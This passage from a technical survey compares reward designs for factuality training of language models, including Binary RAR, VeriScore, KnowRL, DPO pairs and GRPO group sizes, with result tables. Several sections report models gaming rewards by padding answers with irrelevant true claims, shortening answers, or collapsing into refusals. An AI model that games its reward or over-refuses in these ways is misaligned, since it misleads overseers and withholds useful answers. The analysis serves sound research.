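|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 |
| Supervised | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 63.8% | 69.2% | 41.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 58.7% | 68.5% | 39.6 |
| Judge's rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 68.1% | 67.2% | 42.3 |
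| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 |

Training with the judge's rating as the reward made both models' long answers less accurate. In one published example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1, so the reward did little to discourage the error.

VeriScore comes much closer to Binary RAR. On the 8B model, its long-form error is three points higher, and nearly all of that gap comes from biographies. On WildHallucinations the two are nearly level, at 29.5% and 29.2%. They differ more in their effect on general abilities. VeriScore training lowered the 8B model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while Binary RAR lowered it by less than one. Across all ten general benchmarks, which include maths and code, the model's average went from 61.6 to 59.6 with VeriScore and to 62.2 with Binary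 RAR. Most of VeriScore's loss was on the two open-ended chat tests.

The long-form evaluation extracts and checks claims with the same instructions as the VeriScore reward, so the VeriScore model trained on something very close to the test and still did worse. However, its training stopped at 1,000 steps, half the usual number, because further training damaged its general performance. More steps might have lowered its error rate, but with an even worse AlpacaEval score.

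Binary RAR also made answers shorter. The 8B model's biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims fell by about 16 per biography, but about five remained, so most biographies would presumably still fail a test that required evidence for every claim.

### A full score for "I don't know"

Much of the gain on short answers comes from declining to answer. After training, the 8B model said it didn't know on 55% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions, mostly where it would have been wrong. On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 71% of questions to 27%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. The trade-off was less favourable on GPQA, where wrong answers fell from 50% to 28% and right ones from about 49% to 44%. When the test required an answer to every question, the trained model did as well as the original, so it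 hadn't lost the knowledge.

This restraint is a little surprising, because the reward alone favours refusing every question. "I don't know" always scores 1, while an attempt scores 1 only if it is right. The KL penalty keeps the model from refusing everything, since doing so would make it very different from the starting model.

Other developers have built a preference for answering into the reward. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a refusal 0.1 and a right answer 1. KnowRL is one of five factuality methods that Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* It gives 2 for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Attempting a question with a chance p of being right then earns 2p − (1 − p) on average, which exceeds the 1 for refusing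 only if p is above two thirds.

| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary right-or-wrong score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

Wang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B fit their threshold of 10%. On SimpleQA, a set of very hard factual questions, the model was right 2.7% of the time before training and attempted about 6% of the questions afterward. On TriviaQA, it was right 34% of the time before training and still attempted 60% of the questions afterward.

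However, a high threshold can lead a model to refuse too often. When Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL without its initial supervised stage, or with the learning rate in its released code, the model collapsed into refusals. They also found that the released KnowRL model declines most SimpleQA questions, which raises its published score because that score excludes refusals.

### Whether a strict score resists gaming

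Chen and colleagues argue that an all-or-nothing score is harder to game than claim-by-claim scoring, and that a model can't cheat it with vaguer or shorter answers.

The argument applies well to padding. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and six are supported, for a VeriScore of 60%. Adding ten safe, generic facts raises the VeriScore to 80%, but the strict score stays at 0 if the passages contradict any of the four unsupported claims. Models do seem to learn to pad. In the published comparisons, the VeriScore-trained model drifted toward high-level statements that were true but not very useful. When Amatya and colleagues reran FactGRPO, another method that rewards supported claims, 36% of its biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant to the prompt.

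The argument is much weaker for short answers. The expected VeriScore doesn't depend on length, but the chance of a full strict score falls with every extra claim. If each claim is right 95% of the time, cutting an answer from 20 claims to 10 raises the chance of a full strict score from 36% to 60%. The strict score therefore encourages shorter answers more than VeriScore does.

Chen and colleagues found that with a weight of 0.001 on the KL penalty, the model learned to give brief, uninformative answers that had few errors but did badly on AlpacaEval. Raising the weight to 0.003 fixed the problem. So the penalty kept the model from resorting to short answers, but only when its weight was right to within a factor of three.

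#### What the penalty preserves

A later version of the paper, for the 2026 ICML conference, adds a theoretical result: Binary RAR makes responses with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free responses. A standard formula shows why. If training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, the best possible model gives each response y the probability

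π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model, r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add to one. Every error-free response has r = 1, so they all get multiplied by the same number. If one was twice as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards. A graded reward would multiply them by different numbers, and anything that the scorer happens to like, such as a certain style, would become more common. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation means that it doesn't maximize exactly this objective, but the formula is a useful guide.)

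The formula also explains why a model can learn to refuse obscure questions much more often than familiar ones. Suppose that on an obscure question the starting model is right 5% of the time, says it doesn't know 10% of the time and is wrong otherwise. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the other two in proportion, the model refuses two times out of three. On a familiar question where it was right 90% of the time and refused 1% of the time, the same training makes it answer correctly 99% of the time.

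Training that preserves the distribution among error-free responses can still make responses shorter overall, because short ones are more often error-free. Suppose the starting model writes 10-claim and 30-claim answers equally often, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of being free of contradictions. About 60% of the short answers and 21% of the long ones have no errors, so after the rest are removed, 74% of the remaining answers are short. If the chance is only 80% per claim, 99% are short.

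Real training also departs from the formula. At a penalty weight β of 0.003 or 0.001, e^(1/β) is so large that the best possible model would never make an error on a training prompt, and the two settings would give practically the same model. But the two runs ended up very different, presumably because the weaker penalty did too little to pull the model back toward fuller answers once it had found short ones that scored just as well.

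#### What the ablations compare

The main comparison, between Binary RAR and VeriScore, changes several things at once. Binary RAR scores the whole response, penalizes contradictions, and gives 0 or 1, while VeriScore scores separate claims, penalizes lack of support, and gives a fraction. Chen and colleagues also tested three rewards in between.

| Reward | Unit checked | What counts against it | Score |
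|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR | Whole response | Contradiction | 1 if there is none, otherwise 0 |
| Rating-based RAR | Whole response | Contradiction | 0 to 10 |
| VeriScore | Each claim | Lack of support | Share of claims supported |
| Binary VeriScore | Each claim | Lack of support | 1 or 0, with a cut-off at a share of 0.5 |
| Conflict-only VeriScore | Each claim | Contradiction | Share of claims not contradicted |

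The rating-based version is the most informative because it keeps the same verifier and passages and changes mainly the score. The model learned to write in styles the verifier rated highly, which supports the case for a plain 0 or 1. However, this version doesn't quite test partial credit, because the instructions define the rating as the verifier's confidence that the response contains no error, rather than how much of the response is right.

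With the conflict-only version, the model produced correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Punishing only contradictions is therefore not enough to prevent gaming.

Binary VeriScore also hurt general quality, and Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that a binary score needs a verifier that judges the response as a whole. But a cut-off of 0.5 is lenient. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 30 gets full marks, and the model can still pass the cut-off by padding its answer. They didn't test a reward that gives 1 only if every claim passes.

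### When every claim needs support

Wang and colleagues trained with an all-or-nothing reward for factual accuracy. A language model split each response into claims and checked them, and the main part of the score was 1 only if the reference material supported every claim. They subtracted up to 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text and up to another 0.2 for answers with little information. They used no KL penalty and replaced uniform groups through dynamic sampling, a technique from *DAPO*.

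Their results for Qwen3-4B show how much the model gave up. The last column multiplies the number of claims by the share that were correct:

| Test | Fully correct answers | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (questions about a supplied document) | 47% → 82% | 8.5 → 4.5 | 7.1 → 4.2 |
| LongFact (long answers without a document) | 38% → 75% | 22.6 → 11.2 | 20.3 → 10.8 |
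| Biographies | 5% → 44% | 16.6 → 5.2 | 4.8 → 2.7 |

The share of fully correct answers rose greatly, but the number of correct claims fell by about 40% or more on all three tests, whereas Binary RAR kept nearly all of them on biographies. The 44% on biographies also overstates success, because the trained models refused about 30% of these questions and an answer with no claims counts as fully correct. A second version of the method, which checked a summary of the model's reasoning, did better, with correct claims rising to 6.1 on biographies and falling only to 14.3 on LongFact.

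Applied to the starting rates, the formula shows that the share of groups of eight that could have been mixed under the strict part of the score was at most 34% on biographies, 98% on LongFact and 99% on FACTS Grounding. The true shares would be lower because questions vary in difficulty. So a reward that requires support for every claim can still produce many comparisons if the model has a document to work from or knows the subject.

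When every answer in a group contains an error, the deduction for bare answers can still push the model toward longer ones. Suppose four of the eight answers are detailed and score 0, and the other four are slightly less detailed and score −0.1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so they get advantages of +1 and −1, as if half had been right and half wrong. Unless dynamic sampling discards the group, the push toward longer answers is as strong as the push toward correct answers would be in a half-right group. Answers still became shorter overall, so the pressure from the strict score must have been stronger.

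Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested the strict score with no bonus for information. A judge labelled each sentence, and an answer earned a reward of 1 only if no sentence was unsupported or contradictory. They used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and 4,000 prompts, half from WildChat and half questions about a document. In early runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, answers became much shorter within a few steps. They added a penalty for very short answers, but the trained model still wrote less than half as many factual sentences as before training (8.6 instead of 19.4).

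The researchers wrote a checklist of key points for each question to measure what the answers were missing. Coverage of these points fell from 36% to 16% on the Llama model and from 46% to 33% on Qwen3-4B. Most of the Qwen drop comes from biographies written without a source. The strict score can't be the cause there, because coverage fell from 39% to under 5% with every reward they tried, including one based only on coverage. On FACTS Grounding, which gives a cleaner picture, fully supported answers rose from 44% to 81%, while coverage fell from 60% to 43% and the number of factual sentences halved.

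The damage extended to tasks where facts hardly matter. Qwen3-4B's win rate in creative writing fell from 21% to 11%. Binary RAR slightly raised the same model's AlpacaEval score. Both experiments used GRPO, groups of eight and prompts from WildChat, and both gave 0 for a single error, so strictness alone doesn't protect a model's general abilities. Binary RAR's good results more likely come from its tolerance of claims that the evidence doesn't address and from a KL penalty of the right strength. No one has yet isolated these factors, which would require training one model on the average of a set of per-claim verdicts and another on the all-or-nothing version of the same verdicts, with the same penalty.

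*From Refuse to Richness* also tried giving the strict score only half the weight, with 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 for being preferred to the original model's answer. An answer with one unsupported sentence could then earn up to 0.5, so rewards could differ even within a group in which every answer had an error. With this mix, 27% of Qwen3-4B's answers were fully supported, compared with 41% under the strict score alone and 21% before training. Coverage rose to 50%, and the win rate in creative writing rose to 29%.

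### Both rewards as baselines in a later paper

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a different method, which teaches a model to label how reliable its reasoning steps are and to build its answer from the reliable ones. For comparison, they trained five models with Binary RAR and with a VeriScore reward. Scores are averages over five tests of long answers, and combine precision (the share of claims that are supported) with recall (whether there are enough supported claims).

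| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither improves the smaller Qwen models much. A combined score could hide a trade of recall for precision, and Qwen3-8B shows a small one. Binary RAR raised its precision from 60.2% to 62.7% and lowered its recall from 79.4% to 76.2%. On biographies, Chen and colleagues cut the share of unsupported claims from 76% to 46% with the same model. *Only Say What You Know* found no such improvement, and the share of supported claims fell slightly, from 30.7% to 29.6%.

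Binary RAR raised recall on Llama-3.1-8B from 67.7% to 81.0% but left precision at about 63%. The model gave more correct facts without becoming more accurate, which is nearly the reverse of what happened to the biographies in the original experiment. These models had first been taught to reason through supervised training, which may account for some of the change.

This setup differed from the original. The training questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and GPT-5 did the checking in the evaluation. The VeriScore reward included extra terms for detail and relevance, meant to prevent the vague or off-topic answers that Chen and colleagues had seen, so Binary RAR was compared with a stronger alternative. Binary RAR may also have been tuned less carefully, as baselines often are, and it is sensitive to the KL weight. Still, the comparison gives good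 reason to doubt that Binary RAR's advantage carries over to other training data.

Similar doubts apply to the whole field. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five factuality methods, not including Binary RAR, and compared the resulting models on the same four tests. Apart from two results on long answers, none was significantly better than the original model. They also found that metrics like VeriScore give credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the question. Filtering out those claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers.

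## Preference pairs built from all-or-nothing marks

GRPO samples new responses at every step, so a prompt whose responses all get the same mark at one step may get mixed marks later. Basic DPO collects its responses once, before training. With all-or-nothing marks, each DPO pair needs one response that scored 1 and one that scored 0, so a prompt without both is left out of training entirely.

### The DPO loss

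For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the same prompt, Rafailov and colleagues minimize

loss = −log S( β log[π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)] )

Here π(y) is the probability of response y under the model in training, and π₀(y) is its probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the starting model. Each logarithm is positive if training has made that response more likely and negative if less likely. S is the logistic function, S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. With a larger β, a smaller shift is enough to lower the loss, so the model stays closer to its reference.

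Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss from the earlier formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. They then assume that the chance of preferring one response to another is S applied to the difference between the two rewards, which leads to the loss.

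DPO uses only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards changes nothing. A prompt whose eight responses all score 1 is therefore as uninformative as one whose responses all score 0.

One step of training on a pair moves the model in the direction

β × S(−gap) × (gradient of log π(y_w) − gradient of log π(y_l))

where the gap is the quantity inside S in the loss. At the start both ratios are 1, the gap is 0 and the weight S(−gap) is 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the right answer ten times as likely and the wrong one a tenth as likely. The gap is then 0.1 × log 100 ≈ 0.46 and the weight falls to 0.39. Pairs that the model already separates well get less attention.

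### How many prompts give a pair

A group of eight responses with k right ones supplies k(8 − k) pairs, so it supplies none if all eight are right or all eight are wrong. The table covers 1,000 prompts with eight responses each and assumes that every prompt has the same probability p of a right response. One value of p is for a twenty-claim answer in which each claim is 90% likely to be right, and the other is for one in which each claim is 80% likely to be right.

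| | p = 0.12 | p = 0.0115 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that score 1, out of 8,000 | 973 | 92 |
| Prompts that give at least one pair | 645 | 89 |
| Possible pairs | about 6,000 | about 640 |
| Mixed groups with only one right response | 61% | 96% |

At the lower p, the developer samples 90 responses for every prompt that yields a pair. Nearly all the pairs also come from prompts with only one right response, which is paired with each of seven wrong ones.

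That makes the verifier's mistakes more harmful. If it passes 1% of faulty responses, it adds about 79 false successes to the 92 real ones at the lower p, so almost half of the preferred responses are wrong. At the higher p, the share is 7%. GRPO would also reward false successes, but it draws new samples as it trains, while DPO reuses the same bad pairs on every pass through its data.

Chen and colleagues didn't run DPO on their binary scores, possibly because too few groups contained both passing and failing responses to form pairs. In a footnote, they explain that they ruled out both DPO and supervised fine-tuning because many prompts yield rewards of zero or one, "which makes data generation inefficient". A shortage of mixed groups is an inference from this footnote. They give no counts, and their reason, taken literally, applies to every prompt, since a binary reward is always zero or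 one. Such a shortage also wouldn't explain why they ruled out supervised fine-tuning, which could use all eight responses from a group where every response passed. They may have meant that too few responses scored 1, or that a binary score can't pick the best of several passing responses.

Their DPO run, which ranked responses by VeriScore, can't show how DPO would have done with strict pairs.

### Pairs ranked by a graded score

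A graded score avoids the shortage of usable pairs, because two responses to the same prompt rarely have exactly the same share of correct claims. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built DPO pairs this way in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, before GRPO existed. They used Llama-1-7B to generate ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims, and a smaller model checked the claims against Wikipedia. Each biography's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported.

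Any two biographies of the same person form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred, unless their scores tie. For m prompts with n responses each, this gives m × n(n − 1)/2 pairs minus the ties, or at most 13,320 for the biographies. A second set, with six answers to each of 900 medical questions, gives at most 13,500.

They also tried a score that needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one.

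An all-or-nothing score would have left them with almost no pairs. The model that they fine-tuned on the sampled biographies, before DPO, made about 12 wrong claims per biography. Graded pairs brought that down to fewer than four. The table shows average claims per response before and after DPO with the Wikipedia-based score:

| Model and task | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 → 14.8 | 12.2 → 3.8 |
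| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 |
| Llama-1, medical answers | 10.8 → 10.9 | 6.3 → 4.5 |
| Llama-2, medical answers | 11.8 → 12.5 | 6.8 → 3.5 |

The number of correct claims held steady or rose in every row. Human raters also found that the share of correct facts in the Llama-1 model's biographies rose from 58% to 85%. In the preprint, the Llama-2 model's error rate is 58% lower than that of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's chat model, on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. In the 2024 conference version, the reductions are 53% and 50%.

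The preferred response in a pair is only less wrong than the rejected one. If one biography has 14 correct claims out of 26 and another has 13, DPO raises the probability of the first, including its 12 errors, unless the training leaves the wrong sentences out of the update. The effect on an error that appears in both biographies roughly cancels, but an error found only in the preferred one is reinforced. Such errors should become less likely over many pairs because they appear more often in rejected responses. The loss also doesn't account for the size of the difference, so this pair starts with the same weight as one that scored 90% against 10%, even though a single misjudged claim could reverse the preference.

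Training on graded pairs could still prepare a model for a strict score. The Llama-2 model ended training with an average of two wrong claims per biography. If those errors fall at random, about 14% of its biographies have none, and 69% of groups of eight would contain both error-free and flawed biographies.

### When length decides the ranking

All-or-nothing marks tend to produce pairs in which the right answer is short and the wrong one is long. If a model writes 10-claim and 30-claim answers equally often, and each claim is 95% likely to be right, the right answer in a random right–wrong pair is shorter 49% of the time and longer 9% of the time. DPO can then lower its loss by making the model's answers shorter, even if they become no more accurate.

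Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *BPPO*, showed how much damage such pairs can do. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with a version of GRPO that samples 16 answers but updates the model on only one right and one wrong answer. They varied which two it kept:

| Right answer kept | Wrong answer kept | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 76.8% | 248 |
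| Shortest | Shortest | 76.6% | 159 |
| Longest | Longest | 75.5% | 297 |
| Longest | Shortest | 74.5% | 493 |
| Shortest | Longest | 39.8% | 117 |

When each pair combined the shortest right answer with the longest wrong one, the model learned to write too little to solve the problems. The method isn't DPO, and always choosing the extremes skews length more than random draws would. But an all-or-nothing factuality score skews pairs in the same direction, even when nobody selects for length.

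The usual precaution is to pair only responses of similar length, for example within 10% of each other. In the 10-claim and 30-claim example, this would discard 58% of the pairs. The loss is greatest when p is low, because a single right answer must then be matched with a wrong one of about the same length. Matching lengths also doesn't equalize the number of claims, because a vague answer can be as long as a detailed one but make fewer claims that could be wrong.

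Graded scores favor short answers less than all-or-nothing marks do, because the share of correct claims doesn't automatically fall as an answer gets longer. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, the total number of claims per biography fell from 26 to 19 with Llama-1 but rose from 17 to 19 with Llama-2.

### Training without pairs, or with new ones

The simplest alternative is supervised fine-tuning on successes alone, often called rejection fine-tuning. The developer samples responses, discards those that scored 0 and trains the model to reproduce the rest. A prompt needs only one success, so all-wrong groups contribute nothing but all-right groups are usable, although they mostly teach the model what it already does. In the example where p is 0.0115, 92 of the 8,000 responses would be left to train on.

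Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs, and raises or lowers their probability relative to the reference model. An all-wrong group therefore contributes eight bad labels. These can make the eight responses less likely, but they don't show what should replace them. If a long answer has 19 correct claims and one error, the correct claims become less likely too. The same 8,000 responses would give 92 good labels and 7,908 bad ones. A developer can offset this imbalance because KTO weights good and bad labels separately.

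Iterative DPO still trains on preference pairs, but after each round the improved model answers the prompts again and the developer builds new pairs from its answers. A prompt whose sampled answers are all wrong yields no pair in that round, but it may yield one in a later round.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, prove a result about small groups in GRPO that also applies here. If the success probability p never drops below its starting value, several small rounds of sampling are at least as likely to find a right answer as one large round at the start. Sixteen samples at a p of 2% include a right answer 28% of the time. Drawing two samples in each of eight rounds, while p climbs by one percentage point per round from 2% to 9%, raises the chance to 60%. The gain depends entirely on p rising, which requires that training on other prompts help with this one. Ellison and colleagues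 found problems for which it hardly did.

| Method | From an all-wrong group of eight | From an all-right group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with strict marks | Nothing | Nothing |
| DPO with graded scores | Up to 28 pairs | Nothing, since all score 100% |
| Successes only | Nothing | 8 examples |
| KTO | 8 bad labels | 8 good labels |
| Iterative DPO with strict marks | Nothing until a later round | Nothing unless a later round includes a failure |

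### How closely GRPO resembles DPO

GRPO with right-or-wrong scores needs the same mixed groups as DPO because it in effect averages over all k(G − k) pairs of right and wrong responses in a group. In the identity from Bay and Yearick, a group's update is proportional to the difference between the average gradients of its right and wrong responses, which equals the average gradient difference over all those pairs.

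DPO's gradient is built from the same differences. On the first step, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, so training on all the pairs from one group would move the model in the same direction as GRPO, ignoring the KL penalty, GRPO's limits on step size and its usual division by response length. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states a general theorem that, with binary rewards, the two gradients combine the same pairwise differences and differ only in the weights, which are all positive.

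*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) argues that GRPO is not equivalent to DPO because they weight pairs differently. The weight GRPO puts on a pair depends on the rest of the group, while DPO's depends only on the two responses and the models. In the paper's example, four responses have rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. The advantages of the top two differ by 2.0 when they form a group by themselves, but by about 0.9 in the full group.

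The same thing happens with all-or-nothing scores, where a right–wrong pair from a group with one success in eight gets about 1.5 times the weight of a pair from an evenly split group. The theorem and the counterexample are compatible. But the methods can combine the same pairs into different overall directions, so "equivalent" is too strong.

Wu and colleagues tested the similarity between GRPO and DPO by running GRPO with only two responses per prompt. If both responses get the same mark, both have an advantage of zero. Otherwise the right one has an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1, much as in DPO with newly sampled pairs. If GRPO needed a large group to estimate the average score accurately, this version should do badly.

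They trained three small models on competition maths, in five runs for each group size. Groups of two reached 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, using an eighth of the samples and 21% of the training time. That percentage slightly overstates how well the small groups did, because it includes what the models could do before training. Groups of two achieved about 94% of the gain in average accuracy that groups of 16 got from training, and between 85% and 103% in individual runs.

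Groups of two may reduce performance more on hard problems. On the 2025 AIME, the chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts was lower with groups of two in four of the five runs, once by almost ten points, though a test with 30 problems is noisy. A drop would make sense because a group of two contains one right and one wrong answer with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a sampled answer is right. That probability is at most 50%, and only 2.3% when p is 0.0115. The average update is then proportional to p(1 − p), as in Dr. GRPO with large groups, so rarely solved problems get less weight than under ordinary GRPO. The argument that many small rounds find as many right answers as a few large ones assumes an equal number of samples, but the runs with groups of two used an eighth as many.

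### What the rest of the group adds

If one pair does nearly as well as 16 responses, most of the 16 must be redundant. Zhao and colleagues measured this redundancy by sampling 16 answers to each GSM8K question, computing each answer's gradient, and comparing the gradients' largest entries. Two right answers to the same question, or two wrong ones, gave far more similar gradients than answers to different questions. The gradients of right–wrong pairs had low, negative similarity.

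Song, Lu and Liang, in a progress report from Tencent AI Lab, found the same split with Qwen3-4B. They saw the gradients for one question fall into two clusters under both GRPO and PPO, and they likened training on right-or-wrong rewards to DPO with freshly sampled pairs. However, they computed the gradients from the training loss, which includes the advantage. The advantage normally has opposite signs for right and wrong answers, so two almost identical answers with different marks would have very different gradients. Some of the separation may therefore come from the marks rather than the answers.

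Training results are firmer evidence. Zhao and colleagues' model reached 76.8% accuracy when updated on one random right–wrong pair from each group, and 76.6% when updated on all 16 answers. Pairs of two right or two wrong answers did worse on both GSM8K and MATH. Keeping only the shortest right answer and the shortest wrong answer made training about five times as fast, partly because the system packed pairs from many prompts into each update.

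The system still had to generate and score all 16 answers, because it couldn't know in advance which would be right and it used all 16 scores to compute the advantages. The savings came after sampling. For a developer building DPO data, the redundancy makes the number of mixed prompts a better measure of a data set than the number of pairs, since seven pairs built around one right answer are much less useful than seven pairs from different prompts.

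## Rewarding each factual claim separately

Per-claim rewards can be averaged into one score or credited to each claim separately. In the answer that puts Ryan Coogler's Oscar win on March 16 instead of March 15, suppose the other three claims are correct. Averaging gives the whole answer 0.75, so the film's title and the wrong date get the same advantage. Claim-level credit applies each verdict to the words that made the claim, so it can raise the probability of the title and lower that of the date.

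### Averaging the verdicts into one score

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about a question before writing a long answer. During training, VeriScore counts the claims in each answer (T) and the ones that web evidence supports (F). The reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

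The first term is precision, the share of claims that are supported, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail on a logarithmic scale, so each further fact adds less than the one before. For the third term, the original model writes its own answer to the question and judges whether that answer or the one being scored is better. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

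Suppose one answer makes five claims, all right, and another makes 20, of which 17 are right. Leaving the judge aside, they score as follows:

| Reward | 5 of 5 right | 17 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Share of claims right, F/T | 1 | 0.85 |
| F/(T + 1) | 0.833 | 0.810 |
| With detail term, λ = 0.01 | 0.851 | 0.838 |
| With detail term, λ = 0.1 | 1.013 | 1.099 |

Adding 1 to the denominator lowers the short answer's score by a sixth and the long one's by only a twenty-first, so most of the gap in precision disappears. The detail terms differ by log 18 − log 6, or about 1.10, so the long answer scores higher once λ exceeds 0.024/1.10, or about 0.022. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, one on each side of that threshold. They set μ to 0.1, and a bonus of that size would reverse the ranking in any of the last three rows if the judge preferred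 only the lower-scoring answer.

VeriScore also has a formula for combining precision with detail, and Luo, Peng and colleagues use it in their evaluation. The score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Recall is F/K, capped at 1, where K is the number of correct claims expected for that kind of question. If K is 20, the short answer scores 0.40 and the long one 0.85. If K is 5, they score 1.00 and 0.92. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call K semi-arbitrary and report the number of supported claims instead. Their choice of λ is just as much a judgment call, because it also determines how much added detail makes up for an error.

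### True claims that don't help

Rewarding precision alone discourages any claim that is less certain than the rest of the answer. If 28 of 39 claims are right, F/(T + 1) is 0.70, and another claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 70% likely to be right. This threshold rises as the answer becomes more accurate. A model can meet it by saying only what it is surest of, by making claims too vague to be wrong, or by changing the subject. Adding a detail term with λ = 0.01 lowers the threshold to 69%, and λ = 0.1 lowers it to 61%. With either setting, the reward doesn't depend on whether the claim answers the question.

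For example, when asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version of the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that few details were available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but mostly irrelevant to the question.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared different weights on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

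| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01), relevance | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.1), relevance | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

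The model with the highest precision wrote the least useful answers. Adding a detail bonus to the precision reward led the model to pad its answers with general truths. This improved both factual measures, but the win rate fell to 37%. Replacing the detail bonus with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54%, and precision was less than two points lower than with training on precision alone. The paper's main model uses only precision and relevance, with λ set to 0.

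Training on precision alone didn't make answers less detailed in this experiment, although Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that it can. The number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, but the answers became less relevant.

They also trained a model with DPO, on pairs ranked by precision. It reached nearly the same precision as the main model, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The choice of algorithm explains only part of this low win rate, since GRPO with precision alone also lost to the original model more often than it won. Pairs were easy to find. With ten answers per prompt, about 3,700 of roughly 4,000 prompts gave a pair that differed by more than ten points in precision but by no more than about 10% in length.

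### A checklist of facts for each question

When a question is about Leon Wildes, a reward that counts supported claims gives a fact about immigration law the same credit as a fact about him. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (KLCF; Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts only facts from a list prepared for each question.

They sample eight answers from the base model, extract the claims, and check each one against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become the checklist. The supported and refuted claims also serve to train a small model that estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up. During reinforcement learning, each checklist item is either consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Three scores follow:

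- recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)
- precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)
- truthfulness = the average estimate over all claims in the answer, on the checklist or not

The best weights were 0.25 for recall, 0.25 for precision and 0.5 for truthfulness, plus smaller terms for readability, length and format. Suppose the checklist has 20 items, the short answer covers five correctly, and the long answer gets 17 right and three wrong. If the truthfulness model judges every claim correctly, these three terms give the short answer 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.81. The long answer scores 0.85 on all three measures, so its total is slightly higher, at 0.85.

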